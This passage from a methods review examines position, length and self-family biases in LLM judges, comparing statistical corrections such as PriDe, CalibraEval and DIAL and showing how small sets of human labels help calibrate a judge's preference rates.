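The improvement was only 0.026 even for a judge that changed half its verdicts. One likely reason is that the study drew its ordered pairs at random, so neither essay in a pair was more likely to come first. Position bias therefore acted mostly as noise, much of which averaged out over thousands of comparisons.

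Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared two ways of using a judge's outputs from both orders. The first combined the verdicts from each order, counting contradictory ones as a tie worth half a point. The second averaged the probabilities before taking a verdict. When Llama-3.1-8B could answer "better", "worse" or "tie", averaging probabilities instead of combining verdicts raised its accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners, from 56.7% to 73.1%. With only two possible answers, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 74.2%. Both methods give the same result when the two verdicts agree, so the whole gain came from pairs that a swap-consistency filter would discard.

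GPT-4o gained only 0.3 points in the three-answer test, because it contradicted itself much less often. Llama's gain came with a higher mean squared error, which penalises confident mistakes. The error rose from 0.240 to 0.265 because the combined verdict was a single winner even when the averaged probabilities were nearly equal. Reporting the averaged probability instead of a winner reduced the error to 0.222.

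### What written reasoning does to the probabilities

When a judge writes out its reasoning before answering, that reasoning mostly determines the choice before the judge outputs "A" or "B". Wang, Zhang and Choi measured the spread of GPT-4o's probabilities on a scale where an even split between the two options would score 0.50. On RewardBench, the average spread was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it.

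Reasoning also made position bias more extreme. The average gap between GPT-4o's judgments in the two orders was almost the same with reasoning (0.086) as without (0.087), but the average squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight, was 0.083 with reasoning and 0.037 without. With reasoning, the two averages are nearly equal, which can only happen if almost all the gaps are close to 0 or 1. So GPT-4o was nearly certain in both orders when it reasoned, and on about 8% of pairs it was certain of opposite answers. Without reasoning, it had more small disagreements and fewer complete reversals.

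Skipping the reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 88.6% to 90.5% on the same test with two possible answers, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 74.2% to 68.6%.

The choice of correction also matters far more when probabilities are near 0 or 1. Suppose the judge gives the first position 0.9999 when the target is there and 0.99 when the other option is there. Averaging the probabilities gives the target 0.505, while averaging the log-odds gives 0.91. The 0.91 depends entirely on the difference between 0.9999 and 0.99, which a slight change in the prompt could easily alter.

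### Estimating the bias from a few pairs

Showing every pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. PriDe, a method that Zheng and colleagues developed for multiple-choice questions, needs both orders for only a small sample, such as 5% of the items. With two options, it works as follows:

1. For each sampled pair, average the logarithm of each position's probability over the two orders. Each text appears once in each position, so the effect of content cancels.
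2. Convert the averages into probabilities that add up to 1. These are the position prior, an estimate of how the judge would divide its choices if content had no effect.
3. Average the priors over the sampled pairs.
4. Show each remaining pair once, divide each position's probability by its prior, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

The example pair gives the first position a prior of 0.87. If the judge sees a new pair once and assigns the first option a probability of 0.80, dividing by the prior lowers it to 0.38, so the second option wins.

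Zheng and colleagues found that a prior estimated in one subject area worked reasonably well in others, but accuracy could fall slightly when the areas were very different. They recommend re-estimating the prior when the material changes. This matters even more for preference rates, because the same judge can favour opposite positions on two kinds of text.

*CalibraEval* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the bias multiplies the odds by a constant. Its method shows the judge each sampled pair in three versions: the original, one with the texts swapped but the labels left in place, and one in which each text moves with its label. It then looks for a curve that converts observed probabilities into corrected ones, so that each text gets nearly the same probability in all three versions. The curve can have any shape as long as a higher observed probability never produces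 a lower corrected one.

The table gives the consistency of the verdicts across versions, averaged over three benchmarks, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge | No correction | PriDe | CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 31.1 | 37.4 | 39.2 |
| ChatGPT | 40.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 |
| Qwen-72B | 77.5 | 77.9 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 77.5 | 78.5 |

Simply telling the judge to avoid position bias made five of the six judges in the study less consistent.

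CalibraEval's advantage is modest, and the scores favour it because they measure consistency, which it optimises. But it also raised ChatGPT's accuracy on RewardBench from 65.3% to 67.1%, compared with 66.4% for PriDe. Llama-3-8B remained very inconsistent after either correction. This would be expected if its bias varies between pairs, because when only the winner matters, both methods, like the reweighting, amount to applying the same threshold to every pair.

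A recent test on a related task is less encouraging. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B sort texts into ordered categories, such as five grades from very negative to very positive. PriDe raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, but it also raised the share of answers that changed when the label order was reversed by 0.7 points. An older correction, which estimates the bias from a prompt with no real content, lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and raised the share of changed answers by 3.3 points. Sorting single texts is different from choosing between two, so PriDe may still help with pairs, but researchers should check that it reduces flips on their own data.

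*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) trains the model itself to depend less on the order of the options, and uses PriDe and CalibraEval as baselines. This training may produce a better grader, but it is less useful for measuring what an existing model prefers, since it could change the preference along with the bias.

### When the probabilities are hidden

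Many commercial services return only text, or the probabilities of only some tokens. OpenAI's interface gave Wang, Zhang and Choi probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens. Those usually include "A" and "B", but when they asked GPT-4o for a score from 1 to 99 without reasoning, about a tenth of the probability fell outside the 20.

Turning off reasoning may not restore useful probabilities either. Wang, Zhou and colleagues disabled it in ten leading models, and most still generated hidden tokens before a one-character answer. Four of them averaged between 156 and 512 hidden tokens per question. A probability read after reasoning, whether hidden or visible, describes the judge's certainty after one line of thought, and another attempt might lead to the opposite answer.

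The alternative to reading the judge's probabilities is to ask it the same question repeatedly and count its answers. Zheng and colleagues drew 100 answers per prompt from GPT-3.5-turbo, whose probabilities were not available. Counting brings back sampling error and the problem of empty cells when the judge is nearly certain. But when a judge reasons before answering, repeated answers include the variation between lines of reasoning, which a single probability leaves out.

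## What does removing position bias leave uncorrected?

Removing position bias leaves a judge's other biases in place, such as a preference for long answers or for text from its own model family. Even an accurate corrected preference rate doesn't show how often people would choose the target, or how often the target is better. Collecting more comparisons from the same judge often can't settle either question, but a small set of human labels can help.

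### The judge's preference and people's

In the running example, correction raises the judge's rate from 58% to 63% or 70%, depending on the correction model. The 220 trials give no information about how often people would choose the target, because no people took part in them.

Even after correction for position bias, a model judge's preference rate can differ greatly from people's. In the study of AI-AI bias, model judges usually chose product descriptions written by GPT-4, while human raters usually chose those written by people. Correcting the judges' rate for position would widen that gap.

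Strong models also disagree with people fairly often. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged 39,716 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already voted on and matched the human choice 68% of the time. Some of the mismatch probably arises because people disagree with each other.

### Why more comparisons don't reveal a taste for length

When Xu and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with the same content, it chose the more elaborate or more heavily formatted answer every time, although obvious filler lowered an answer's chances. Because the content was equal, better content can't explain these preferences. In ordinary data, elaborate answers may also be better, and then we can't tell from the model's choices whether it favored elaboration or quality.

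To see why, let s be the quality of a text in log-odds, and let x be 1 if the text is elaborate and 0 if it is terse. The judge's taste for elaboration is c, and its position term is β. When text i comes first, the log-odds of choosing it over text j are

s_i - s_j + c(x_i - x_j) + β

If we add δx_i to the quality of each text i and lower c by δ, for any number δ, the quality difference rises by δ(x_i - x_j) and the taste term falls by the same amount. The log-odds therefore stay the same for every pair in either order. Both versions predict the same choices, so we can't tell which is right, however many comparisons we collect.

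In the running data, the preference strength is 0.52. Suppose the target is elaborate and the other option is terse. The target could be better by 0.52 if the model has no taste for elaboration (c = 0), exactly as good if c = 0.52, or worse by 0.48 if c = 1.

The position term doesn't have this problem, because order varies within a pair. Swapping two texts reverses the sign of their differences in quality and length, but β still increases the preference for whichever text comes first, so a and b were enough to calculate β for the running data.

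Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of verdicts from four open-weight judges. They moved c up to 1 above or below its estimate, refitted everything else, and measured how well the model fit the verdicts. The fit stayed the same to four decimal places, even in sets with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. The algebra guarantees this result, and they say it would not surprise a specialist in psychological testing. They object to researchers reporting values of c as if the comparisons had measured them.

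### When correcting for length helps

Software will still return a value of c if the researcher adds a prior, here an assumption that favours small values. The fit then counts as bias any part of apparent quality that correlates with elaboration, which is correct only if elaborate texts are no better on average.

The table gives the results when this assumption was true and when it was false. Recall is the share of the best texts that the fitted ranking puts at the top.

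| Data | Is length or elaboration a sign of quality? | Recall without correction | Recall with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers, Llama-3.1-8B | no, by design | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| SummEval news summaries | yes | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Nectar chatbot answers | yes | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Simulated judge with no bias | no, by design | 0.86 | 0.79 |

The last row shows the loss from estimating biases that do not exist. Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred terse answers, had a similar loss, from 0.93 to 0.87. The strongest judges found all the best answers with or without the correction.

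Correcting for position alone did not improve average recall for the five judges that strongly favored elaboration. Their recall was 0.61 both before and after Xu and colleagues combined the two orders by majority vote, compared with 0.85 when the model included elaboration. The first fit already used both orders, so the vote had little position bias left to remove.

In simulations, the correction helped less as the correlation between quality and elaboration grew, and it began to do harm at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60. That point depended mainly on the strength of the bias and the number of texts, so there is no general threshold.

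### Writing the same content twice

A researcher who controls the texts can measure c directly by writing a terse and an elaborate version of each piece of content and having the judge compare them in both orders. If the two versions have the same quality, the log-odds of choosing the elaborate one are c + β when it comes first and c - β when it comes second, so their average is c.

Xu and colleagues analysed the same verdicts with and without this assumption, and found that the verdicts contained information about c only when they made it. Under the assumption, with just eight contents, the verdicts were about 49,000 times more likely at the best value of c in the range than at the worst, and this ratio grew rapidly with more contents.

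The method depends on changing the style without changing the quality. The added clauses in this study sounded authoritative but added no information. In real answers, extra explanation often helps the reader, and this design would count a preference for it as bias.

A cheaper safeguard is to apply the length correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with a few trusted comparisons, from people or a strong judge, at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. With 40 trusted comparisons, this rule applied the correction in 59% of cases where elaboration was irrelevant to quality and in none where length did indicate quality. Average recall in the first group rose to 0.76, compared with 0.85 if the correction were always applied. With five trusted comparisons, the rule wrongly applied the correction twice in 6,000 decisions.

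### Favouring one's own model family

The same difficulty arises when judges and candidates come from the same model families. Liu and colleagues give an example with two families, A and B, each with one candidate and one judge. Both judges choose each candidate half the time. Two explanations fit equally well:

| | No favouritism | Offsetting leanings |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of candidate A minus candidate B | 0 | 1 |
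| Judge A's leaning towards its own family | 0 | -1 |
| Judge B's leaning towards its own family | 0 | +1 |
| Either judge chooses candidate A | 50% | 50% |
| A judge with no family leaning chooses candidate A | 50% | 73% |

Swapping the order of two texts can't show whether a judge model prefers one because it is better or because it comes from the judge's own model family, since each text's family is the same in both orders. A judge from a third family can help, because it should also prefer the text if the text is better, but not if the first judge was only favouring its own family. This works only if the third judge has no other reason to favour either family, such as a similar writing style.

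Katoch and colleagues fitted position, length and family terms together on MT-Bench and estimated that GPT-4 adds 0.41 to the log-odds of choosing models from its own provider. They describe the data as GPT-4's judgments. If GPT-4 was the only judge, no one can tell from the choices alone whether those models gained from favouritism or were better. Katoch and colleagues warn that correcting for known biases is "necessary but not sufficient" to show that the scores measure what they should.

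An experiment can separate a judge's favouritism towards its own work from its response to style or quality by controlling what it knows about authorship. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections rather than generated text, where style and quality mix. The judges did not favour their own selections when they did not know who had made them. When quality was matched, labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Some of the favouritism measured on ordinary text may therefore be a response to style or quality.

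### What human labels add

Knowing how often a judge agrees with people is not enough to correct its preference rate. Suppose a judge chooses the target in 58% of trials and agrees with people 68% of the time. If people agree with 68% of its verdicts whichever option it chose, they prefer the target at a rate of

0.58 × 0.68 + 0.42 × 0.32 = 0.53

But the judge might instead agree with people on 68% of the pairs where they prefer the target and 68% of the pairs where they prefer the other option. If people prefer the target at rate t, the judge prefers it at rate 0.68t + 0.32(1 - t). Setting this equal to the judge's rate of 0.58 gives t = 0.72. Overall agreement is 68% in both cases.

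A labelled sample settles this by showing how often the judge agrees with people for each option they chose. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses these separate agreement rates, as in the calculation that gave 0.72. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tests both routes on human votes between chatbots, using labels for a random 10% of each set of 414 to 494 pairs. Each set then has fewer than 50 labels, so the estimated agreement rates would be rough.

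Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, extends the idea to judges that give scores. The procedure has four steps:

1. A cheap judge scores both answers to every prompt, and the difference is its margin.
2. A trusted source labels the better answer on a small sample.
3. The researcher fits a curve that converts each margin into the probability that the trusted source prefers the target.
4. The average of these probabilities over all prompts is the target's win rate.

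Sood's estimated slope converts a margin of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 into a probability of 0.60. The average is correct if the curve also holds for the unlabelled prompts.

Sood's data support using margins more than they support the win rates, which the study did not compare with known values. The judge, GPT-4.1-nano, gave 61% of answers a score of exactly 0.85. When two answers had different scores, the trusted label favoured the higher one 73.6% of the time. For answers to the same prompt, the figure was 84.6%, but that is based on only 26 pairs. Eighteen of them included a deliberately unhelpful answer, and the judge got all of those right. It got four of the other eight right, no better than chance. The trusted labels came from GPT-5, so the study doesn't show how well the method recovers human preferences.

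Sood's model has no position term, which is harmless here because the judge scored each answer alone. If the judge compares answers directly, either the labelled sample needs the same mix of orders as the rest of the data, or each order needs its own curve. For the judge in the running data, choosing the target when it is second is much stronger evidence of a preference than choosing it when it is first.

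### Correcting order first and people second

Cai and colleagues' method, DIAL, corrects for position bias and fits human preferences in separate stages. It first fits a log-odds model with a position term to each judge's choices, which gives every candidate a score free of that judge's position bias. It then combines the judges' scores into a consensus and fits that consensus to people's choices using a limited number of human comparisons.

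The saving comes from estimating fewer numbers. Ranking 20 candidates from human votes alone requires estimating 19 independent scores, while the simplest version of DIAL estimates one number and multiplies all the consensus scores by it. This changes how strong people's preferences are predicted to be, but it can't change the ranking except by reversing it. An adaptive version lets the human votes change the consensus itself. It gives the judges the weight that is expected to best predict human votes left out of the fit.

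In simulations with ten candidates and at most 200 human comparisons, the simple version raised the rank correlation with the true order from 0.75 to 0.98. This was a favourable test, because the simulated people shared the judges' consensus exactly. When the judges' choices had extra variation that the model did not include, the correlation was 0.78 to 0.90 for the simple version, 0.89 for human votes alone and 0.91 to 0.93 for the adaptive version.

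Cai and colleagues also tested DIAL on real votes, with more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between chatbot answers, some samples of fewer than 800 human comparisons did not produce a finite ranking of the 20 candidates. DIAL's ranking agreed well with the held-out human ranking even with smaller samples. But the judges' overall consensus did not fit votes on non-English prompts. A statistical test rejected it every time in the largest samples, and never rejected a consensus fitted to those prompts alone. Human labels for one kind of material may therefore be a poor guide to preferences about another.

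The benefit is much smaller for a single win rate. In *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), combining 100 human labels with a calibrated judge reduced the mean squared error by about 2% compared with the labels alone. With 400 labels, the reduction was about 3%. Two methods that used the judge's scores without this calibration had errors more than 300 times as large as those from the labels alone.

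Human labels can contain position bias too. DIAL has no position term for people, so any position bias they have carries into the result. A small bias has little effect if each option comes first equally often, but it could shift the result if one option usually came first. *BayesJudge* accounts for human error more fully. It estimates the judges' position biases jointly with a table for each rater of how often they report each verdict when another is correct.

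### Is there a preference without position?

Two texts in a prompt always have an order, so nobody can observe the judge choosing without one. The corrected share therefore describes a situation that never occurs, whereas a sports team can play without home advantage on neutral ground.

The order-averaged rate can still be useful. Liu and colleagues set the position term to zero when they compare candidates, and restore it when they predict what a judge will choose. Cai and colleagues likewise distinguish a "position-debiased latent preference" from an "order-averaged protocol probability". In the running data, the first is 0.63 and the second is 0.58, and only the first allows a fair comparison with a less biased judge.

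This view fits the definition of preferences in *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) as stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks. Such a disposition can exist even if position decides many individual choices. In the study, 20 models chose tasks and then carried them out, and more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

A model whose choice flips with the order can still have a preference. In the test with paint colours, models that almost always picked by position at temperature 0 often showed a preference once their answers became more random. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) takes the stricter view that such a model "is not expressing a preference", which is too strong as a general rule.

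Economists have argued about the same problem in people. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, study choices that change with something arbitrary, such as whether a pension plan enrols workers automatically. Under plausible restrictions, they can identify the preferences of people who choose the same way however the options are presented. To extend the result to everyone else, they would need to know how people's preferences relate to how strongly the presentation affects them.

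The running example has the same gap if the judge has fixed answers and flips only towards the first option. The judge might prefer the target in all of the pairs where its answer flips or in none of them, so its overall preference rate could be anywhere from b = 0.28 to a = 0.88. Every correction that gives a single figure adds an assumption about those pairs.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* objects to the project of recovering people's true preferences from inconsistent choices. It argues that economists who attempt this imagine a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and take the agent's rationality for granted. The log-odds model doesn't need to assume that a judge contains such an agent. It assumes that one preference strength per pair and one position term can predict the judge's choices in both orders, which can be tested. If the position term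 changes from text to text, that assumption is false, and it becomes much less clear what the corrected share describes.

For a model already in use, the order in which options actually appear often matters more than the corrected preference rate. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that models gave identical investment portfolios different weights when their labels or positions changed. It also points out that people who delegate decisions to a model give authority to whatever preferences govern its choices. In practice, those preferences include one for the top of a list. If a shopping assistant behaved like the judge in the running data, a seller would win 88% of the time when listed first and 28% when listed second. Neither 0.63 nor 0.70 would match the seller's win rate in either position.

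Unlike position, length and style are part of the text being judged, so whether to correct for them depends on the research question. If judges choose model-written descriptions because they are more elaborate, a researcher who wants to know which description is better should remove that effect, but one studying whether human sellers will lose business to sellers who use AI should leave it in, because the elaborate style is part of what human sellers have to compete with.
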